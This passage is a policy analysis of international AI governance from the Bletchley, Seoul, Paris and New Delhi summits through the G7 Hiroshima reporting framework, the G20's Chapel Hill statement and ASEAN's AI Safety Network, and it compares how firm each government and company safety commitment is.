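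Britain and the United States had different objections. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. On that account, Britain wanted more on at least one part of AI safety. Washington gave no comparable explanation, but JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States seems to have objected to international governance as such, and to the accompanying agenda of inclusion and sustainability.

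Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the summit had sidelined discussion of risk and that many experts worried about deeper divisions between countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the meeting a missed opportunity.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the first of the four summits to be held in the Global South. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a "$200 billion boost" alongside the declaration. Early counts of the endorsements differ because governments kept joining. The total rose from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had signed, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: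 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not, and neither did South Africa, which had signed in Paris. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, so roughly a quarter of them did not endorse the declaration.

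The terms were very light. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources, and taking note does not imply approval. They write "we will" in only one sentence, where they promise to "work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", on how AI could serve humanity.

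The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk". The passage closest to the subject, on "secure and trusted AI", contains a clause much like a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without mentioning ways to address them or saying what might go wrong. The drafters may have worked from the older text or arrived at the phrase independently.

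In the declaration, the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone may adapt. Engineers might find it useful for testing models, but no government committed to using it. The declaration has no real clause on dialogue about risk. The governments looked forward to "continued cooperation" on AI's benefits and did not mention another summit.

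The New Delhi declaration contains no global governance of AI, which helps to explain why the United States could sign it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected such governance. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position in Paris, because the New Delhi text is even vaguer on national security and governance. Britain's priorities may have changed, or it may have been reluctant in 2025 to sign a text that the United States would not. The British government denied at the time that it was following the Americans.

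The companies' promises also changed. At Seoul, AI developers promised to manage severe risks. In New Delhi, their commitments included one on sharing data about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such data could help governments track AI's effect on jobs, but it has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

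### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva meeting is on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its two priorities as AI's contribution to prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of the technology. The word "safe" has returned, but the phrase covers only the use of AI, not how companies develop it.

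Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading preparations for the Geneva summit. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and will not let sponsors influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government wants partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches" that last beyond the summit, and it has not committed to a declaration. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in a series of preparatory events.

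Each gap between summits has been longer than the one before. Just over six months separated Bletchley from Seoul, and sixteen will separate New Delhi from Geneva. AI models have meanwhile improved faster, so developers now release several generations of them between a promise to look at a risk "at the next summit" and the summit itself.

### The scientific report and the safety institutes

The report that Britain announced at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

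An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The ministers there looked forward to the final version "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France", and Bengio's team published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before that summit opened. A second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The report treats misuse and malfunction as separate kinds of risk and places loss of control under malfunction. Loss of control therefore still received a long and regular review after it had nearly vanished from the leaders' texts. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report.

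The network of safety institutes also came from a weakly worded promise. Britain and the United States had announced the first two institutes around the time of Bletchley, government bodies that would test models and study their risks. The leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in an annex to the Seoul declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wrote that next steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported this as an agreement to launch a network. The leaders had not committed to that, but the network was later launched.

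Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders were the Seoul group without Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. Several institutes have since run joint exercises to test the same models and compare results, including in different languages and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Two institutes can get different results from the same model because they phrase or score a test differently, so these comparisons matter if governments are to rely on each other's findings.

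Two of the institutes and their international network dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. In June, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. Its new name describes the members' joint work fairly accurately but no longer indicates its purpose.

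### The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Four more had joined by the Paris summit, and the British government added the later signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's summary, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists three "outcomes", under which companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it.

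The companies' most testable promise was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, each company defines the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and describes how it will stay below them. If it can't, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the passage quoted by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Governments had not committed themselves to anything so drastic. When METR made an early comparison of such policies, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published detailed ones.

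METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies in March 2025, the month after the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published theirs in early February, shortly before the summit, and xAI's was still a draft. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. Of the original 16 signatories, 10 had kept the promise. The total was still 12 in December 2025.

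To help the companies, researchers at the British institute described what a good framework should contain. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides a framework into identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, meaning who in the company decides and who checks.

The published frameworks were thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the non-profit group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so the companies could have done much better by adopting one another's practices.

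| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, although companies could copy existing models from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer. In analysis, however, even the best practices combined reach only 28 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used unmeasurable terms such as "severe". For loss of control, the companies mostly described research still to be done.

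Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could too. Most qualified major decisions, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate". Governments had used "as appropriate" in much the same way at Bletchley.

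These scores measure what a company has written down, and it may do more or less in practice. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, so low scores may be natural in a field this young. It also builds on a risk framework that SaferAI helped develop, and a different group might have chosen other criteria. Still, the criticism of vague language doesn't depend on the exact percentages, since anyone can read the clauses.

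The record fits the earlier point about p, the chance that others notice a broken promise. Most of the large American developers published a document, which anyone can check, but hardly anyone can tell whether a company has broken a clause that says it "may consider" a pause.

Lawmakers have since built on the promise, which helped to establish a type of document that some companies must now produce by law. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they supply a framework to the regulator. Fining companies for breaking their own rules, as California does, gives their lawyers a good reason to keep those rules vague, unless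 the law also sets a minimum for what they contain.

### Did a wider membership empty the texts?

Critics of the series can point to a simple pattern. As more governments signed, they wrote less about safety.

| Summit | Endorsements of the main text | Uses of the word "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 12 |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | 8 |
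| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 4 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | 0 |

The proposed explanation for this pattern is that governments with little in common can agree only on commitments that require no sacrifice from any of them. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developers and tend to care more about access to AI than about thresholds for models built elsewhere, so a host that wants their support will write about access.

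Seoul does not fit very well with the idea that larger groups wrote vaguer texts about risk. Its leaders were the smallest group in the series, yet they wrote about risk in more general terms than the 28 countries at Bletchley had. Its ministers were nearly three times as numerous and wrote the most precise passage in the series. Newcomers did not outvote the original group either. Of the 28 countries that had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 26 later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

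The choice of host probably explains more of the shift away from safety. France and India both wanted a summit about investment and access, and the French summit had lost "Safety" from its title eight months before Donald Trump returned to office. The new American policy then made it harder to return safety to the agenda. No member had a veto, so India could have kept a strong paragraph on frontier risk, but the United States would probably not have signed. Wide membership hurt the safety agenda mainly indirectly, by making the number of signatories a measure of success.

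Defenders of the summits reply that the declarations matter less than the technical work, which continued after the summits' theme changed. This argument has considerable merit. Bengio's team delivered its report on time for both later summits. The institutes kept testing models together after several had changed their names, and the companies' frameworks were incorporated into law. By 2026, all of this work had its own staff or legal basis and did not need a new statement from leaders every year.

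But most of the work that survived creates little conflict. Every institute gains from a reliable test, and a government can read a scientific report without having to act on it. The thresholds from Seoul, by contrast, could have led governments to restrict their own developers while rivals carried on, and the ministers let the deadline pass. The institutes are also less secure than the defence implies. They depend on the budgets of a few governments, any of which could close its institute without breaking a promise in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

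## The G7 and the G20: one promise with a reporting system and one without

Like most of what outlasted the AI summits, the G7's main promise on AI has its own staff. In 2023 the G7 governments wrote a code of conduct for AI developers. Since 2025 companies have reported publicly on how they follow it, through a system that the OECD runs. The G20 has had AI principles since 2019 but no reporting system. Neither forum has a permanent secretariat, so the lack of one does not explain the difference.

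### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 leaders' summit it hosted in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders endorsed two documents for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The guiding principles are eleven short instructions, and the code of conduct explains what a developer should do to follow each one.

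The first two points matter most for AI safety. Developers should look for dangerous abilities before they release a system, partly through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. After release, they should keep looking for misuse, accidents and new vulnerabilities. The code lists risks that deserve attention, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code was more specific about loss of control than anything the governments at Bletchley agreed two days later.

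Under the other nine points, developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose how they manage risk, protect their models from theft, label AI-generated content, fund safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The governments only "call on" companies to do all this. The one promise they made themselves was to work with the OECD and others on tools for monitoring whether companies follow the code. Italy took this up as host in 2024. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the members' digital working group asked the OECD to find ways to monitor "voluntary application", and the leaders backed a reporting framework at their summit in Apulia. CADE's *OECD introduces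 reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the leaders endorsed the code.

### What a company fills in, and what nobody checks

A company answers the questionnaire online. The questions follow the code and cover risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They also cover subjects such as security and content labelling. The answers describe methods and governance in prose, with no common scale. The OECD publishes them in full under the company's name and invites the company to update them every year.

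Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised at the launch to take part. In the first round, 19 organisations submitted reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The total had reached 24 by late 2025, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site.

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?* It found that many of the organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). This is encouraging but hard to generalise, because the respondents volunteered and described their own practices, and developers with poor practices had good reason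 not to take part. Advisory firms and educational institutions also answered, so "many organisations" does not mean many frontier developers.

The analysis could not establish whether the answers were true. The OECD says that listing a company is neither an endorsement nor a certification, and that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. If a company writes that it tests every model before release for whether it could help with biological weapons, the framework does not require it to hand over the results, and no inspector checks whether the tests took place. Publication therefore exposes a broken promise mainly when a company pledged to report and then did not. Consumer protection authorities in several countries could still act against a company whose false answers mislead the public.

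The answers are also hard to compare because they are written in prose. Observatorio Global UDLAP considers flexibility one of the framework's greatest strengths, because very different organisations can adapt their answers, but also a limitation. One company may describe its red-teaming in a sentence and another in several pages, and a reader can't tell from the length which company tests more thoroughly. Because the full texts are public, outside researchers could at least score the answers, as SaferAI did with the companies' safety frameworks after Seoul.

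The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller firms. The questions are simpler, and they now differ according to whether an organisation develops models, builds applications on them or only uses them. They also cover AI agents. At the launch, 55 organisations had pledged to report, more than twice as many as had done so by late 2025. The OECD asked organisations to submit reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis.

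The list covers less of frontier AI than its larger number of companies suggests. It includes the Paris transport operator, an online clothes shop and a preparatory school. Only five of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are on it: Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral's inclusion is a gain because it had published no safety framework by the end of 2025. Anthropic and Google, which had both answered the first questionnaire, are missing, though a company can report at any time without having pledged. Meta, xAI and the major Chinese developers are on neither the 2025 list of pledges nor the new one.

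### The leaders' texts of 2025 and 2026

Canada hosted the G7 summit at Kananaskis in June 2025, where the leaders agreed on six joint statements, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025). The statement on AI, "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025), is mostly about getting governments and small businesses to use AI. It uses the phrase "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" instead of the Hiroshima documents' "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The word "safe" appears only in the title of an older action plan on work, and "risks" appears only in a sentence about poorer countries, which fear "disruption and exclusion" from the new technology.

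The G7 leaders at Kananaskis kept the Hiroshima process but changed its purpose. In 2023 it was meant to make developers manage the dangers of their systems. Now the leaders wanted to use its results "to foster trust" so that small firms and their customers would adopt AI more readily. They promised to publish a toolkit for organisations that use AI and to "raise awareness" of the reporting framework, but they did not ask any developer to report.

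The leaders gave firmer instructions on the subjects they cared about. They told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year, and the energy ministers met that deadline, producing the plan in Toronto on 30 and 31 October. The G7 Research Group counted 21 commitments in it. The group puts members' average compliance with their AI promises since 2018 at 92 per cent. In December the industry and digital ministers of the G7 (2025) reported that they had held the "rapid solution labs" for AI in government that the leaders had announced.

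Before France hosted the 2026 summit at Evian, the preview volume *G7 France* expected a focus on improving AI safety. The digital ministers partly met that expectation in Paris on 29 May, the day after the new questionnaire came out. The G7 (2026) ministers recognised that criminals and others might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but they did not mention loss of control. They commended the revised framework and promised to start discussions, under the French presidency, on making different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare, with members of the international network of AI institutes taking part. This is a good dialogue clause by the standards of the subject, because it has a topic, participants and an implied deadline at the end of the year.

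The need for consensus also weakened the same text's coverage of AI's environmental effects. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the United States resisted language on these effects and that the ministers settled for a passage about energy consumption alone. The copy in the University of Toronto's archive has two stray closing square brackets in the paragraph on energy and AI, presumably left over from the negotiation.

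At Evian, from 15 to 17 June, the leaders adopted nine texts, none of them devoted to AI. The main passage on AI risk is one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Citing the rapid advance of frontier models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. This was a return to the subject of risk after Kananaskis, but the leaders set no date for the work and did not ask for a report.

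The firmest AI safety promise at Evian concerned children. In a separate call, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the leaders said chatbot developers should apply safety settings for minors by default. They asked ministers to assess progress on protecting minors online by the end of 2026. Neither this call nor the growth statement mentions the Hiroshima process.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that Evian produced a smaller share of digital commitments than Kananaskis but made up for it in substance. As evidence, Bitter reports that the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The phrase comes from the call on children, where the leaders wrote that scientific knowledge "benefits from" such evaluations. Their stated purpose was to measure AI's effect on minors' safety.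 The leaders promised to support the research, which is useful, but they did not promise to evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risks.

Bitter has a stronger case about the leaders' meeting itself. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined the leaders for a working session on the last day. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company had shut them down worldwide. This gave the other leaders a new reason to worry about depending on American models. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to them, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

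*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026), held after the summit, went much further than the joint texts. The French president described a planned platform where democracies would agree common standards for frontier models and share information on security, and said that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon". Ministers were to finish the work in September. This is Macron's own account, and the leaders' growth statement includes nothing of the kind. No G7 text creating the platform seems to have appeared by early December. The other governments may have agreed to it in private, or Macron may have been describing a French proposal that met no objection.

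### The G20 from Johannesburg to Chapel Hill

South Africa hosted the G20 in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, which ended in September with only a chair's statement, *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* (G20, 2025). The leaders nevertheless included four paragraphs on AI in the declaration they adopted at Johannesburg on 22 November (G20, 2025). They reaffirmed their AI principles and promised to work for "international cooperation and further discussions" to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and reduce its risks. They also recognised the role of the United Nations and welcomed a voluntary initiative on AI for Africa.

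In the passage on safety, the leaders listed about a dozen subjects, including regulation, safety, human rights and "appropriate human oversight", that "must be addressed" to ensure "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The sentence does not specify who must address them. Most of the list comes almost word for word from the declaration that the G20 leaders, including Joe Biden, had adopted in New Delhi in 2023.

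The American government boycotted the Johannesburg summit over South Africa's domestic policies, not AI, and objected to any joint declaration in its absence. South Africa had the leaders who came adopt one anyway, at the start of the meeting instead of the end, as Digital Watch's *G20 leaders seal landmark declaration in Johannesburg* noted. Argentina declined to endorse it. Given the boycott, the declaration is weak evidence that the current American government accepted its language on AI.

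The United States took over as G20 host in December 2025. On 1 September 2026, as ministers gathered for a two-day meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official announced that the United States would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) describes this request as procedural, since the United States opposed institutions that might write rules but proposed no rules of its own. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

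The next day the ministers of the G20 (2026) adopted a statement by consensus, with six "pillars" on innovation policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The statement does not rule out new bodies. The nearest passage calls on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The words that follow, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", read like a concession to the governments that wanted more. They are the only part of the statement that keeps any of Johannesburg's promise of further discussions.

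Here too, the ministers dropped "safe" from their description of AI, leaving "secure and trustworthy". The word "safety" occurs once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data so that goods can cross borders more easily. The ministers did not mention human oversight or any particular danger from AI models, and they affirmed that consumers would decide which models suit them best "through free market competition". Customers can judge whether a chatbot is useful, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and they would not bear most of the harm if it did.

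The ministers mostly used weak verbs such as "aim to" and "seek to" when writing about policy, but wrote "we will" about buying and deploying AI in public services and about training workers. They did "acknowledge" the G20's 2019 AI principles but did not reaffirm them.

A companion text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), says governments should apply each sector's existing rules where they can, write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot deal with, and consider the downsides of adopting a technology late. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) interpreted this as a call to refrain from rules that hinder innovation. That is the main message, but the principles leave more room for new rules than the headline suggests. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026),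 Michael Kratsios, who co-hosted the meeting, gave delivery drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules because aviation law had not been written with them in mind. A government could make the same argument about a model that evades its operators' control, since hardly any sector has rules for that.

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that all 20 countries had agreed, but the list of participants in *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) omits South Africa and includes Poland, which is not a member. The United States had said the year before that it would not invite South Africa. The statement records a consensus only among the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", as the Johannesburg declaration did among the leaders "who gathered" there.

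China and Russia did take part, and agreement was not guaranteed. The finance ministers had met in the same state on 31 August and 1 September, and China accepted only part of their text because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported. The innovation ministers probably found consensus easier because their text committed countries to so little.

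### Preparations for Miami

The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The officials negotiating their declaration held a second meeting in Washington at the end of June. Two anonymous delegates told Patrick (2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*) that the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty, gender and the energy transition, and to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Their account gives one side's view of a private negotiation, and one of them was plainly annoyed. The officials discussed the draft at a third meeting at the start of October, after which Russia's sherpa said preparations were on course, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026).

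The delegates did not list AI among their subjects, but it still features in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026), a collection of leaders' essays for the summit. One of the collection's three themes is innovation through technology, including support for "super intelligence". Xi Jinping's essay calls for just and equitable governance of AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, writes on AI, climate and the agenda for 2027, when Britain will host the G20. The leaders may well borrow their paragraph on AI from Chapel Hill, since every government due to attend has already accepted its wording, and renegotiating it would leave less time for the summit's other disputes.

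### The two promises side by side

The table applies the five questions to the Hiroshima code, together with its reporting framework, and to the Chapel Hill statement.

| Question | Hiroshima code and reporting framework | Chapel Hill statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to act? | Organisations that develop advanced AI; since 2026 the questionnaire is also for those that use it | Each government by itself, often with companies |
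| What are they to do? | Eleven actions, including testing for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents and protecting models from theft | Favour innovation in regulation, use AI in public services, train workers; nothing specific on dangers from AI |
| By when? | No date in the code; yearly updates to reports | No date |
| Who checks? | The OECD publishes and analyses the answers but does not verify them | Nobody |
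| What happens next? | A further analysis of the reports | No review or report; the leaders meet in December |

The code is better on every point, but its advantage is smallest on who is supposed to act. The G7 governments assigned nearly all the work to companies, so a government has not broken a promise if its developers ignore the code. The Chapel Hill ministers did write about what governments should do, but almost none of it concerns safety.

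### How much the host and the secretariat explain

The simplest explanation for the difference is that Japan chose AI risk as a theme in 2023 and the G7 then gave the work to the OECD, which has permanent staff. There is good evidence for this, since the OECD kept collecting reports and revised the questionnaire even though Canada turned the G7's attention to adoption and the Evian leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their main texts on AI. In the G20, South Africa's task force and its initiative on AI for Africa had no comparable support, and the Chapel Hill ministers mentioned neither.

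But the G20 could also have used a secretariat. It has worked with the OECD for years on international tax rules, even though China and Russia aren't OECD members. Its finance ministers rely on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. In the Johannesburg declaration, G20 leaders welcomed the board's review of how countries were applying its recommendations on crypto assets, but they didn't ask anyone to review anything about AI models. Secretariats follow up on promises when governments give them the task, which G20 governments never did for AI.

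The host's influence doesn't explain everything either. Canada and France both had reason to write more about safety. Canada has an AI safety institute and, according to Stan, argued for public safety before Chapel Hill. Yet "safe" disappeared from the G7's description of AI under Canada's presidency, and France's presidency produced a paragraph on risk inside a statement on economic growth. Because the text required consensus, the United States could also weaken what a host proposed, and by 2025 it was the member most likely to do so. No published draft shows that the United States removed the word "safe", though the American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names that year.

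The United States tolerated the Hiroshima framework, and American ministers joined in commending it in May 2026, three months before the White House asked the G20 not to create new oversight bodies. The framework is voluntary, places no duty on governments, and needed no new body because the OECD already existed. It survived partly because it is harmless. A system that verified developers' answers would have met more resistance from the companies and probably from Washington. Still, the public record now contains signed descriptions of how several leading developers say they manage risk, which journalists, researchers and courts can hold against them.

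In 2027 the United States, whose government opposes new AI institutions, will host the G7 and set the agenda for the forum that has a reporting system. Britain, which has a large AI security institute, will host the G20, where there is no such system. If hosts matter most, the Hiroshima reports should lose support and the G20 may adopt something like them. The OECD can keep the questionnaire going under an indifferent presidency, as it did in 2025, but it would struggle to do so if a member objected to the work itself.

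## ASEAN and BRICS: statements that call for new bodies

ASEAN's leaders decided in October 2025 to set up a new body for AI safety, with an office in Kuala Lumpur. The G7, by contrast, could hand its reporting framework to the OECD, which already had staff. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. Less than three weeks later China, a BRICS member, proposed a separate organisation, which had 38 founding members by November 2026.

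### ASEAN's guide for companies

In February 2024 ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, a voluntary handbook for organisations that build or use AI for non-military purposes. It suggests how a company might apply seven principles, including safety, transparency and accountability.

The most practical part covers how much human control a system needs. A company estimates how likely its system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then chooses a matching degree of human involvement. A program that recommends films can run by itself, but if a program helps to diagnose cancer, a doctor should make the final decision. For risks in between, a person can watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. This approach suits a bank or a hospital fairly well, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because even the developer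 may not know in advance what it can do.

Reuters reported in 2023 that European officials were touring Asia to promote binding rules like the EU's, but ASEAN chose a voluntary guide that no regulator enforces. Its secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, called the guide a "baseline standard" that balances AI's economic advantages against its risks, in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (2025). Members remain free to go further, and Vietnam's parliament passed a binding AI law in December 2025.

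The first edition left out generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In January 2025 the ministers approved an expanded guide that covers it, along with a roadmap to 2030. The expanded guide is closer to AI safety because it includes incident reporting, testing and alignment research, but it is also voluntary.

In October 2024, ASEAN's leaders and the Biden administration issued a joint statement on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. They highlighted their "shared interest in unlocking the significant potential" of AI while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2024). ASEAN's leaders used the word "safety" in the name of their next project, although the US government has since moved away from the word "safe".

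### A safety network with an office in Kuala Lumpur

ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The opening of the declaration (ASEAN, 2025) repeats the sentence about "shared interest" from the joint statement with the United States almost word for word. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary.

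The ASEAN AI Safety Network's job is to spread good practice, train people, support research and work with outside partners. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) lists industry and ASEAN's "Dialogue Partners", the states with which ASEAN has formal relations, among these partners. The United States and China are both Dialogue Partners, so the network could in principle work with safety researchers from either country. None of its listed functions would let it inspect a developer or keep a dangerous model off the market.

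The leaders told ministers to define how the network would operate and to find a "sustainable funding model", and Malaysia, which had proposed the network, was to present a formal plan, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported. ASEAN's secretariat is in Jakarta, so the new office will probably depend heavily on Malaysian support. Malaysia treated the project as one of the "Priority Economic Deliverables" of its year as ASEAN's chair, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). That classification may have made a safety body more appealing to governments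 that mainly want growth.

Progress has been slow. In July 2026, nine months after a declaration "on the Establishment" of the network, Kao told a conference in Shanghai that it "will be formally established within this year", according to ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). Any work on testing or incidents had presumably not begun either. The international network of safety institutes launched six months after a leaders' statement, but it had an easier start because several of its members already had institutes. Singapore is the only ASEAN state in that network.

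The Philippines took over as ASEAN's chair for 2026 and chose a different theme. Kao said that members were preparing a leaders' declaration on how AI could help small businesses grow, with an action plan. The G7 similarly shifted its focus from AI's risks to its adoption under Canada. Until the Kuala Lumpur office has its own staff, ASEAN's safety work depends on whether each year's chair is interested and whether Malaysia keeps pushing for it.

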